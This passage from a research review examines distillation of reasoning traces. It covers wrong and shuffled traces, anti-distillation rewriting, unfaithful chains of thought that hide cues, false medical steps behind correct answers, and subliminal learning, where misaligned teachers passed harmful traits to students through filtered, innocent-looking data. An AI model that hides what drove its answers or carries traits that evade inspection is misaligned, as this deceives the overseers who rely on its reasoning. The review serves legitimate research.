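| Short puzzles (bAbI) | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Short puzzles (bAbI) | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Students trained on correct traces scored higher than those trained on incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons and lower in three. The table supports Bhambri and colleagues' conclusion that correct traces don't reliably produce better answers. But training on answers alone beat training on correct traces in five of the seven. Traces of either kind mostly didn't help these students, so incorrect ones could do little harm. The only large benefit was Qwen's on web searches, where incorrect traces produced about three quarters of the gain that correct ones did. Even that benefit is doubtful, becauseQwen scored 3.4% when trained on answers alone while Llama scored 33.4% on the same questions, so Qwen's low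 score may reflect some problem with the form of its answers.

The incorrect traces may also have been less wrong than intended. On CoTemp QA, students trained on them still scored 57% to 75% for quoting the relevant fact, although the traces quoted a wrong one. Perhaps the measure gave credit for partial matches, since facts about the same person share many words.

The abstract reports that correct traces "led to correct solutions only for 28% test-set problems". Judging by the wording, the 28% is more likely the share of all test questions on which both the trace and the answer were right than the share of correct traces that led to a right answer. The abstract doesn't name the data set or student.

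The results on bAbI show how far apart these two figures can be. The trace and answer were both right on 22.6% of the questions. The students quoted the right facts on only 24.7%, so their traces were right at most that often, and at least 91% of the right traces came with a right answer. The answer was also right after at least 92% of the wrong traces. So on these puzzles, a right trace made little difference to whether the answer was right, as Bhambri and colleagues argue. But the 22.6% figure is low because the traces were rarely right, not because right traces led to wrong answers.

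Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether right traces and right answers tended to occur together. They found no statistically significant link and concluded that the two were independent, but failing to find a link doesn't prove that none exists. They also ran the test on students that had learned to write wrong traces before right answers, where a link was least likely.

### Traces that people like and students don't

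In another experiment, Bhambri and colleagues compared four kinds of trace for the questions about dates: DeepSeek-R1's original traces, GPT-4o-mini's summaries of them, explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing R1's trace and answer, and the correct two-step traces. All but one of the four students, Qwen3-8B, did best with R1's original traces. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, a second 2025 paper by Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, reports that all four students did worst with the two-step traces, whether correct or incorrect.

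The researchers then recruited 100 people, showed each of them five examples of one kind, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5.

| Statement or question | R1's traces | Summaries | Explanations | Two-step traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It helped me understand the model's conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| It had no major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

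People therefore gave the lowest ratings to the traces that usually produced the best students. Bhambri and colleagues recommend designing training data separately from explanations for users, which seems sensible. But their results don't show that being hard to read makes a trace more useful to a student. In one example, R1 goes through nine of a woman's employers and compares each set of dates with her time at a company called TDC. The two-step trace only names the relation and quotes the two facts that fit. R1's version is tedious to a reader who can see the dates, but it writes out comparisons that a small model may need. The two-step trace skips them, yet people gave it the highest rating for completeness. These ratings seem to measure how easy a text is to follow, much as Jacovi and Goldberg warned.

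GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanations after R1 had already answered, but in the first person, as if it had worked out the answer itself. The students did better with these explanations than with the two-step traces. A trace can therefore be useful training data even if it didn't produce the original answer, at least compared with a bare template.

### Wrong digits and shuffled steps

Researchers have more to alter in long traces on hard mathematics problems. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model. They then repeated the training with altered traces and averaged the scores on four mathematics tests.

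| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 56.7% |
| Original traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that reached a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| All sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the written solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

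Differences of two or three points mean little here. For example, removing a fifth of the sentences with words like "wait" did more damage than removing half of them. But the large differences are clear, and Li and colleagues concluded from them that students learn from the structure of a trace and hardly at all from the content of its steps.

The results for digits don't support the second half of that conclusion. When the researchers replaced 70% of the digits, a tenth of the replacements would have matched the original by chance. If we ignore the damage to the surrounding numbers, the right digit still appeared with probability

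0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

and each of the nine wrong digits with probability 0.07. A student that learned these odds exactly, and always wrote the likeliest digit, would make no mistakes. When the researchers replaced every digit, all ten became equally likely, and the student scored far worse than it had before training. Presumably it had learned to write random digits. In that case, the student was learning from the content all along, and the random errors in the milder version mostly cancelled out.

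Consistent errors would be a better test. If researchers changed every 7 in the traces to a 2, the most likely digit would be wrong and the errors could not cancel out. If a student trained on those traces still did well, that would be much stronger evidence that the content of the steps doesn't matter.

The evidence about order is more convincing. In a shuffled trace, a result can appear before the working that produced it, so a student that imitates the trace has to state results it hasn't yet derived. The model trained on shuffled traces learned the phrases that accompany checking without learning to check. It began more than 92% of its responses with an expression such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider.

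### Rewriting a trace to make it teach badly

Order also matters in work on preventing distillation. Some developers want to show users a model's full reasoning without letting competitors train on it. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) removed self-talk, such as "Hmm" and "let's see", from traces and moved intermediate conclusions ahead of the reasoning behind them. Mathematicians often state a lemma before its proof, so people can follow this order easily. In a survey of 31 people, most judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals.

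Students learned less from the rewritten traces than from the originals. On four tests of mathematics, coding and science, a student with 14 billion weights averaged 60.8% with the original traces and 49.8% with the rewritten ones. A student with 32 billion weights averaged 69.8% and 63.7%, respectively. Ding and colleagues point out that a person can read a conclusion first and check it against the argument, but a model that writes its conclusion first can't use the argument to reach it.

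These scores combine the effects of both changes. In Li and colleagues' study, removing every sentence with words like "wait" lowered the score by only about three points, so the reordering may account for most of the drop, although the two studies used different traces and tests.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, used a language model to rewrite traces so that students would learn less from them. In their optimised version, a second model proposed rewriting instructions, and the researchers kept those that most reduced the accuracy of trial students. The rewriting had to keep the final answers correct and the text coherent. It reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3%, and stronger students lost more. Ma and colleagues suggest that stronger students were better at learning the corrupted reasoning. If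 so, the content of the traces strongly affected what the students learned.

### How much a shorter trace can teach

If much of a long trace is unnecessary, developers should be able to shorten it without losing much. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Two other models then shortened the traces to between 8.6% and 21.0% of their original length on average.

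In all 14 combinations of teacher, student and training method that the researchers tested, full traces produced a more accurate student than shortened ones. The table shows three students of the Qwen teacher, each trained by adjusting only a small set of added weights.

| Student | Full traces | Cut to 14.2% | Cut to 8.6% | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 52.8% | 50.6% | 50.0% | 39.0% |
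| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7% | 62.0% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.2% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 78.1% |

Griot and colleagues say that students keep up to 96% of their accuracy with shortened traces, but the largest student in the table keeps 91% with no traces at all. It is therefore more informative to measure how much of the improvement over answers alone survives the shortening. In the table, this ranges from 42% to 84%, which is still a lot for traces that are at least 85% shorter.

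To test whether the choice of words mattered, the researchers also cut off the full traces at the length of the shortest rewritten ones. Truncation was clearly worse than rewriting for Llama-3.1-8B and, with the lighter training method, for the smallest student. For the two largest students, truncation was about as good as the more aggressive rewriting. So the choice of words matters for some students, though the rewriting models had the advantage of access to the answer, so they could keep whatever led to it.

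The loss from shortening has two possible causes, which the experiment doesn't separate. The short traces may omit something the student needed to learn, or they may teach it to write too little on new questions. Students that learned from shortened traces wrote 3 to 19 times less, which gave them fewer tokens to compute in.

It also shows that scores for training on answers alone can be misleading. When the researchers adjusted all the weights, Qwen3.5-9B scored only 55.0% and the smallest student 0.1%. Nearly all their replies ran to the length limit because these students had not learned when to stop, so their scores are weak evidence about the value of reasoning traces.

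### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement seems to depend on whether the student needs a trace. On bAbI, students got almost everything right after training on answers alone, so even a completely wrong trace could do little harm. Wrong traces can do more harm on hard mathematics problems, where students need the intermediate results. This matches evidence that chains of thought affect a model's answer most when the model needs them. Whether the student needs the trace is probably a more useful distinction than whether the task is formal, such as a maze, or open, such as questions about a text. Unrelated traces helped one model with mazes but had no effect on another.

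What a student learns from a trace also depends on its earlier training. A model that starts with random weights can use any A* trace to learn that cells have neighbours and that paths avoid walls. Qwen3-8B may have learned enough about grids in pretraining to learn the task from the answers. Earlier training could also protect a student from bad traces, because a model that can already multiply has less to learn from the digits in a trace, whether they are right or wrong.

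Ding and colleagues offer a more precise account of what a student takes from each token. During training, the student gives a probability pᵢ to every possible next token i, and its scores for these tokens then shift towards y, the token that the trace actually contains. The squared size of this push is:

Σᵢ pᵢ² + 1 − 2p_y

Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the student gave the one in the trace a probability of 95%, the squared push is 0.005. If it gave that token 5%, the squared push is 1.805, so the push itself is 19 times as strong. A student therefore learns almost nothing from a sum it would have written anyway, and much more from a step it would not have taken, such as dropping an approach that looked promising. This could explain why the order of steps matters so much when the student can already do arithmetic.

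But an improbable token can push the student strongly without teaching it anything useful, as a random digit would. Ding and colleagues found that "Hmm" and "Wait" remained less probable than the average token throughout training, and they infer that such words influence the student disproportionately. It could equally mean that the student never learned to predict when the teacher would use them. Researchers could test whether improbable steps teach the most by removing the steps a student finds least probable from one set of traces and an equal amount of more predictable text from another. If they do, a student trained on the first set should perform worse than one trained on the second.

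## Does training on reasoning traces pass on the teacher's reasoning?

A student trained on reasoning traces usually becomes more accurate and starts to write like its teacher. It could do both without reaching its answers the way the teacher does, because it is trained only to predict the teacher's words. Studies have found that some of the teacher's habits carry over to new problems, but also that the steps students write can become less reliable while their answers improve.

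### The standard recipe

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *HEAL*, set out the usual method. The developer has the teacher answer each question several times, keeps the traces that end in the right answer, and trains the student to predict the kept text one token at a time. For a question q, a trace p and an answer a, the student's loss is:

L = −Σₜ log S(pₜ | q, p₁…pₜ₋₁) − Σₖ log S(aₖ | q, p, a₁…aₖ₋₁)

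S is the probability the student gives to the next token after reading everything before it. The first sum covers the trace and the second covers the answer. A token that the student gives a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and if training raises that probability to 90%, the token adds 0.11. With a 1,000-token trace and a five-token answer, 1,000 of the 1,005 terms in the loss come from the trace.

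The recipe doesn't check whether the steps are true. Training gives tokens in false and true statements equal weight, and the filter checks only the final answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solution to the competition problem, which cited a "careful examination" the model had not written, would pass because its answer was right. The filter is especially weak on multiple-choice questions. A teacher guessing at random among four options would get at least one right answer in eight attempts 90% of the time, and the developer would keep whatever reasoning came with it.

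The training loss also doesn't measure whether the student uses the trace. When the student predicts the answer, its context contains both the question and the trace. If it gives "95" a probability of 90%, its loss is the same whether it took the number from the trace or computed it from 36 + 59. The objective only trains the student to give the teacher's text a higher probability, although Zhang and colleagues write that it "strictly compels" the student to mimic the teacher's step-by-step process.

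Another drawback of the filter is that it removes the problems the teacher can't solve. Even with 64 attempts, Qwen3-32B found no right answer to about 13% of hard problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. A developer can recover such problems by giving the teacher the answer and asking for a trace that leads to it. But Zhang and colleagues warn that the teacher may then take shortcuts, such as "Since the reference answer is 36, the Final Answer is 36". A less obvious shortcut would look like ordinary reasoning, and the student would learn from a justification that played no part in finding the answer.

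### Tracing a student's sentences

One way to look for transfer is to ask which model a student's sentences most resemble when it works on new problems. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, had distilled students answer questions from competition mathematics and graduate-level science. They then gave each sentence, with the text before it, to the teacher, to the student as it was before distillation, and to the distilled student. For each model, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the sentence's tokens. They sorted the sentences into four kinds:

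- **Shared.** All three models gave the sentence nearly the same probability, within 0.1 of each other.
- **Teacher.** The teacher gave it a clearly higher probability than the original student did.
- **Student.** The original student gave it a clearly higher probability than the teacher did.
- **Boosted.** The teacher and the original student gave it similar probabilities, but the distilled student's was different, and usually higher.

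The researchers counted a difference as clear if it exceeded a threshold between 0.1 and 0.2, which they chose separately for each model and test to keep the categories distinct.

Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the students' output on average. Teacher sentences were most common early in a response, where the students analysed the question and planned what to do. In the two smaller students, with 7 and 8 billion weights, they were also more common in right answers than in wrong answers. To check the method, the researchers analysed a student of DeepSeek's R1 as if its teacher had been OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Teacher sentences then became the rarest kind, so the method seems to detect something specific to the real teacher.

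The 70% overstates how much came from the teacher, because the original student was about as likely as the teacher to write the boosted sentences. The student could already write them, and distillation made it do so more often. In the smaller students, the boosted sentences were more common in wrong answers.

Some sentences classified as teacher sentences may not have come from the teacher either. The 7-billion-weight student started from a model that works well only up to about 4,000 tokens, and soon after that point almost all of the student's sentences were classified as teacher sentences. Liu and colleagues attribute this to patterns inherited from R1. But a model working beyond its usual length would probably assign a low probability to any sentence, even a line of arithmetic it could easily have written earlier, and the method would then classify that line as a teacher sentence.

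Averaging over a whole sentence can also hide a disagreement about its most important token. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens, one of which is the result of a calculation. The original student gives every token a probability of 95%. The teacher does the same for every token except the result, which it gives only 5%. The sentence scores 0.95 for the student and 0.82 for the teacher. The difference of 0.13 is below the threshold of 0.15 that Liu and colleagues used for one of their students, so they would treat the two models as about equally likely to write the sentence, although the teacher would rarely write that result.

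The link with right answers is only a correlation, but the researchers tested it in a further experiment. For each training question, they kept the one trace out of several that had the most teacher sentences. Students trained on these traces scored on average 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points higher than students trained on randomly chosen ones. This selection also favours long traces, but it worked better than choosing the longest trace, so length probably isn't the whole explanation. So there is reasonable evidence that students learn to write things their teachers would write, and that this helps them. The method compares only the probabilities of text, so it can't show whether the student computes those sentences as the teacher would.

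### Which sentences the models attend to

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) looked for similarities inside a teacher model and its student. A language model draws on earlier text through attention heads, which give each earlier token a weight when the model processes a new one. Some heads repeatedly put most of their weight on a few earlier sentences. The researchers identified these heads in both models, fed both the same 128 traces from the teacher, and scored each sentence by how much attention it received from later text.

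They compared the two models' scores before and after the student trained on the teacher's traces. The table shows how closely the models' rankings of all the sentences agreed (rank correlation, maximum 1) and how much their top five sentences overlapped (the number in both lists divided by the number in at least one).

| Student | Mathematics: ranking | Mathematics: top five | General knowledge: ranking | General knowledge: top five |
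|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| After distillation | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the sentences that organise the teacher's reasoning. But most of the agreement was there before distillation. In mathematics, the overlap rose from roughly 2.5 shared sentences out of five to 2.9. The earlier agreement may exist because both models react to the same features of the text. The researchers also didn't compare the student with one trained on another model's traces. Any practice with long mathematical reasoning might teach a model to attend to sentences that set out a plan, whoever wrote them.

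The study covers only one pair of models, and the teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was itself distilled from R1. Attention shows where a model may be getting information, but not how the model uses it.

### Trace length and human response times

Another test is whether students write longer traces for the same problems as their teachers. In 2025, de Varda and colleagues reported that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning write longer traces for problems that take people longer to solve. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested whether distilled models show the same pattern. The first phrase in their title refers to a man who tried to copy how people walked in Handan and forgot his own way of walking.

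Researchers gave six kinds of problem, including arithmetic, syllogisms and everyday judgements about causes, to R1, six of its students and six ordinary models from the same families as the students that had not been through reasoning distillation. They then correlated the logarithm of each model's reasoning length with the logarithm of human response times. The average correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.34 for its students and 0.53 for the ordinary models. The students' reasoning lengths therefore matched the pattern of human response times less closely than those of R1 or the ordinary models, although the students were more accurate on average than the ordinary models (90.0% against 85.7%).

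The ordinary models that Hu and colleagues treat as the students before distillation had extra training in following instructions. Hu and colleagues compared the 7-billion-weight student with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, but according to Liu and colleagues, that student was built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which lacks this training. Some of the drop from 0.53 to 0.34 could therefore come from the missing instruction training rather than distillation.

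The researchers also measured how closely each model's pattern of long and short traces matched R1's. The average similarity was 0.39 for the ordinary models and 0.32 for the students. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), so the study gives little support to the idea that distillation makes a model less like its teacher. But it does suggest that training on R1's traces did little to make the students allocate their effort as R1 does.

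The researchers explain the results with a "Linear Inflation Law", according to which students multiply the length of their original output by about 2.44, however hard the problem is. Their own correlations contradict this. If a student wrote 2.44 times as much on every problem, then:

log(2.44 × length) = log 2.44 + log length

Adding the same constant to every value doesn't change a correlation, so the students would still have scored 0.53. The 2.44 figure comes from comparing the models' average tokens per correct answer, so it shows that students write much more overall, but not that they lengthen every response equally.

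Trace length is an indirect measure of reasoning. Some researchers have argued that long traces may be for show, while de Varda and colleagues replied that trace length tracks recognised kinds of difficulty. Small models may also struggle with different problems than their teachers do. A student might follow R1's method faithfully but need 500 tokens for a comparison that R1 handles in 50, which would lower its similarity to R1 on Hu and colleagues' measure.

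### Better answers with worse steps

The strongest evidence that a student model doesn't fully learn its teacher's reasoning comes from medicine. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on reasoning that DeepSeek-V3.2 had written for US medical licensing questions. They tested the student on 1,273 new questions before and after training. Its accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3% with one answer per question, and from 74.7% to 84.4% when it took the most common of 64 answers. Its confidence also became a better predictor of whether its answer was correct.

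The researchers split one response to each question into steps and had another model, Kimi K2.6, judge each step separately. They gave it the question, the right answer and the step, and told it to ignore the step's tone and consider only whether the step was factually wrong. Two other models judged steps from the first 500 questions, and a clinician judged 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. The table shows the percentage of steps each judge found wrong, excluding steps on which a model judge was undecided.

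| Judge | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.6 | 50.3 | 17.3 |
| GLM-4-32B | 9.7 | 17.3 | 6.9 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 18.2 | 26.0 | 12.7 |
| Clinician | 27.4 | 40.7 | 2.4 |

Every judge found more errors after distillation and rated the teacher's steps the most reliable. The student had trained on fairly clean reasoning but learned to write much less reliable reasoning.

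The judges' error rates differ so widely that we shouldn't conclude that half of the student's steps are false. The two smaller judges also provide weaker evidence than they seem to, because they left 52% to 76% of the steps undecided. If we count all the undecided steps as correct, the increase in errors shrinks to 1.6 percentage points for GLM and 0.25 for Hunyuan. Kimi left only about 9% undecided, and its increase stays at 18 points whether those steps count as right or wrong. The clinician's check is valuable because it doesn't depend on a language model, but it is small. If the clinician judged about 50 steps from each model, the 13-point difference between the student before and after training has a standard error of about 9 points, so it could be due to chance. The difference from the teacher is too large to be explained by chance.

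The share of wrong steps rose partly because the student wrote fewer correct ones. Kimi's counts work out to about 5.6 correct and 2.4 wrong steps per response before distillation, and 3.2 of each afterwards, so errors rose by about a third and correct steps fell by about 43%. Some of the missing correct steps could have been headings or other easy material, but the gap was still 17 points when Jiang and colleagues excluded such steps.

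They also tested whether the student's new style had misled the judge. The original student tended to write numbered outlines and the distilled one wrote smoother prose, so they had Kimi rewrite each in the other's style. The gap remained at about 19 points, averaged by question. There was also still a gap when they divided the text differently or withheld the right answer from the judge. Kimi both rewrote and judged the text in the style test, so that test isn't fully independent, but together the tests make it unlikely that formatting explains the result.

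Keeping only training traces with right answers did not prevent the problem. On the 784 questions that the student got right both before and after distillation, the share of wrong steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. If a developer then trained another model on the student's correct responses, more than a third of the steps in the training data would be wrong by Kimi's count.

### How accuracy and reliability can move apart

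Taking the most common of 64 answers can turn a small shift into a large gain. If a model gives the right option 28 times and a wrong one 32 times, switching three answers from the wrong option to the right one reverses the result. The average share of right answers among the 64 rose only from 71.4% to 76.2%. Distillation corrected the most common answer on 159 questions, and on 123 of these the right option was already the original student's second most common answer. On 40 other questions, distillation changed the most common answer from right to wrong.

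Choosing slightly better among familiar options takes little new medical knowledge, but writing like an expert takes a lot. Suppose the teacher rules out a drug by naming the enzyme it blocks. A student that hasn't learned about the enzyme can still learn to name a specific mechanism at that point in the argument, and will fill in a plausible one. Gudibande and colleagues warned about this kind of guessing. The distilled student also used cautious words about as often as before, so readers couldn't tell from its tone that more of its claims were false.

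The effect depends on the student, the teacher and the subject. When the teacher was the weaker Qwen3-14B, the student's majority-vote accuracy rose only to 78.8% and its step errors to 41.1%. The next table shows the other main tests. Their accuracy figures are based on one response per question, and Kimi judged the errors.

| Student and questions | Accuracy (before → after) | Step errors (before → after) |
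|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, licensing exam | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, licensing exam | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, licensing exam | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B, licensing exam | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, other medical exam (MedMCQA) | 59.6% → 59.4% | 32.2% → 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, hard clinical cases (MedBullets5) | 53.4% → 57.4% | 65.5% → 78.4% |
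| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 92.4% → 92.6% | 6.7% → 11.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, school science (ARC) | 92.6% → 94.6% | 9.2% → 8.6% |

Jiang and colleagues argue that the risk is greatest when a short answer leaves most of the explanation unchecked and the student is good enough to imitate an expert without having the expert's knowledge. School science seems to fit this account, because its explanations are short and closely tied to the answers, and errors there barely changed. They suggest that Mistral-7B, a much weaker student, learned real medical skills from the traces. But the judge was undecided on 14.9% of Mistral-7B's steps after distillation, up from 0.1% before. If all those steps were wrong, the model's error rate would not have improved.

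They also count school mathematics as outside the effect, because the teacher's steps there contained more errors than the student's did before distillation (8.8% against 6.7%). After distillation, though, the student made more errors than the teacher, while its accuracy hardly changed. The loss of reliability may therefore extend beyond medicine, though it was much smaller in mathematics.

The audit measured whether the steps were true, not whether they faithfully described the student's computation. If a student rejects a drug because it has wrongly learned that the drug is unsafe in pregnancy, and its trace gives that reason, the step is false but faithful. A rise in false steps means readers should trust the content less, but it doesn't show whether the traces describe the student's computation better or worse than before.

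### How far students rely on their traces

False steps do more damage if the student uses them to reach its answer. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared three students distilled from R1 with two reasoning models whose training included reinforcement learning and three instruction-tuned models, which wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt told them to. The questions covered common sense, law-school admission tests, short mysteries and graduate-level science. The researchers made each model answer before writing any reasoning, then let it reason and answer again.

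The distilled models changed their answer 65% of the time, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the other reasoning models. Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend heavily on their chains of thought, while the others often use theirs to justify an answer they already have.

The 65% probably exaggerates the difference. Without a trace, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got only 19% of the common-sense questions right, about the same as guessing among five options. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size and family, got 87% without a trace. The distilled model probably did worse because it had learned always to reason before answering, not because it had lost that much common sense. If its answer without a trace was a random guess, that answer would differ from its final answer about 80% of the time, whatever the trace contributed. The distilled model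 could sometimes answer directly, since it scored 86% on reading-comprehension questions from the law-school test both with and without a trace.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tracked the models' confidence in their final answer as the reasoning progressed. In the distilled models, this confidence often rose sharply near the end, frequently at the last step. The researchers take this as a sign that the whole trace was needed, but the last step often states the answer, and a model can easily become confident in an answer it has just written down.

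Jiang and colleagues made a similar measurement on one model before and after distillation, a fairer comparison. After distillation, the probability that Qwen3-8B gave to its eventual answer before any reasoning fell from 0.75 to 0.64, and the lowest probability it gave to that answer partway through fell from 0.69 to 0.49. The distilled student therefore appeared to settle on its answer somewhat later, although it too may have become worse at answering on demand. If it did settle later, some of its false medical claims may have helped it reach its answers. Distillation would then have made its reasoning less accurate but possibly more faithful.

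### Cue tests on distilled students

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also ran cue tests, which measure faithfulness more directly. One cue was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and the other was an answer hidden in the question's metadata. The table shows how often a model's chain of thought gave the cue as a reason for the answer when the cue had changed that answer. The rates are corrected for random switches, and merely mentioning the cue did not count.

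| Model | Professor: common sense | Professor: science | Metadata: common sense | Metadata: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Instruction-tuned** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2% | 11% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| **Distilled from R1** | | | | |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42% | 46% | 2% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 34% | 51% | 7% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33% | 43% | 41% | 17% |
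| **Reasoning models** | | | | |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 42% | 68% | 44% |
| QwQ-32B | 42% | 41% | 72% | 33% |

The distilled models credited the professor far more often than the instruction-tuned models did, and about as often as the other reasoning models. This is some evidence that training on traces can pass on a tendency to disclose influences. But R1 itself was not in the comparison, so we can't tell how much of its behaviour the distilled models picked up. The 39% that Chen and colleagues found for R1 isn't directly comparable, because they used different questions and hints.

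The habit didn't extend reliably to the metadata. The two smaller students almost never acknowledged its influence, while the largest did so fairly often on common-sense questions. This may be because traces often discuss what the user said, so a small student can learn to comment on a professor's opinion without learning to report influences in general. Or the smaller students may not have recognised the metadata as the reason for their answers.

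A student's trace could also affect its answer while leaving out what caused that answer. When R1-Distill-Qwen-7B followed a cue on common-sense questions without crediting it, its confidence in the cued answer tended to start low and rise as it wrote. The trace seems to have led it to that answer through other arguments, although the low starting point is hard to interpret because the model's first answers were unreliable. By contrast, QwQ-32B's confidence in the cued answer on science questions was high from the start, even when its chain of thought later credited the cue.

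Developers therefore need to test a student separately from its teacher, and with more than one kind of cue. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would look about as faithful as QwQ-32B in a test that used only the professor's opinion, but their scores on the metadata test differ by 33 to 70 percentage points.

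## What can pass to a student that no reader can see in the data?

Someone who inspects training data can remove wrong answers, false steps and bad advice. But a student can also acquire its teacher's traits from data in which people find no sign of them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*, and *Nature* published their work in April 2026.

### The owl experiment

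Cloud and colleagues made an ordinary model into a teacher by giving it a system prompt, a standing instruction that a model reads before each request. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) quotes its opening: "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." The teacher then continued lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), which repeats the experiment, gives an example in which the request contains 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and the teacher continues with 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436.

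The researchers discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They then trained the original model, without the prompt about owls, on the remaining lists. They tested this student by asking it for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. Both groups trained on lists of numbers from the same kind of model, so training on numbers can't by itself explain the difference. The prompt that gave the teacher its favourite must have changed the numbers in a way that affected the students.

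### Misaligned teachers, code and reasoning traces

Cloud and colleagues also used misaligned teachers, meaning models with harmful tendencies. Students trained on these teachers' number sequences gave harmful answers to other questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Traits also passed to students through computer code.

In another experiment, the teacher had become misaligned after training on insecure code. It wrote chains of thought for mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right answer and showed no misalignment. Students trained on these traces became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. The usual filter for reasoning distillation would have kept all of this data.

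The researchers looked for clues their filters might have missed. They asked language models to classify the data, gave models examples of it in a prompt, and read many examples themselves, but none of these methods reliably revealed the trait. These results don't rule out faint clues, especially in reasoning traces, which can contain more of them than lists of numbers can.

Changing the student model provided stronger evidence that the numbers did not contain a message about owls that any model could interpret. Numbers from a teacher based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of another GPT-4.1 nano, but not those of Qwen2.5. Such a message should have changed Qwen2.5's preferences too.

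### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a small image classifier. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their teacher and student start with identical random weights, and each has 13 outputs, ten for the digits 0 to 9 and three spare ones with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. Its spare outputs also change, because they depend on the same inner layers.

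Each student then trains only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It never trains on a digit, a label or the teacher's ten digit outputs. Even so, the students recognised 55% of handwritten digits on average, with individual students ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would get about 10%. By contrast, the student in Hinton and colleagues' experiment that learned about the digit 3 without seeing one had the teacher's probabilities of "3" to learn from.

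### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain these results. Its core is short if the student minimises squared error.

Let θ be the starting weights that teacher and student share, and let f(θ) be the model's outputs on the student's training inputs. The teacher has since moved by a small step d. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, so that each entry gives the effect of one weight on one output. For a small enough d, the teacher's outputs are:

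f(θ + d) ≈ f(θ) + Jd

The student starts at θ and minimises half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's:

L(w) = ½ ‖f(w) − f(θ + d)‖²

At the start, w = θ and the student's error is about −Jd. The gradient is Jᵀ times the error, which is −JᵀJd. Training moves the weights against the gradient, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η:

step = η JᵀJd

The inner product shows whether this step points the same way as the teacher's:

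d · step = η dᵀJᵀJd = η ‖Jd‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the student's first step can't point away from the teacher's. The inner product is zero only if Jd is zero, which means the teacher's change had no effect on the outputs the student imitates. The argument doesn't depend on what those outputs mean.

The result also applies to the trait itself if the teacher acquired it through one small training step. The direction d is then the one that most quickly reduces the teacher's error on the trait, so a small enough student step that partly follows d will reduce the same error. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive this version for the digit experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*.

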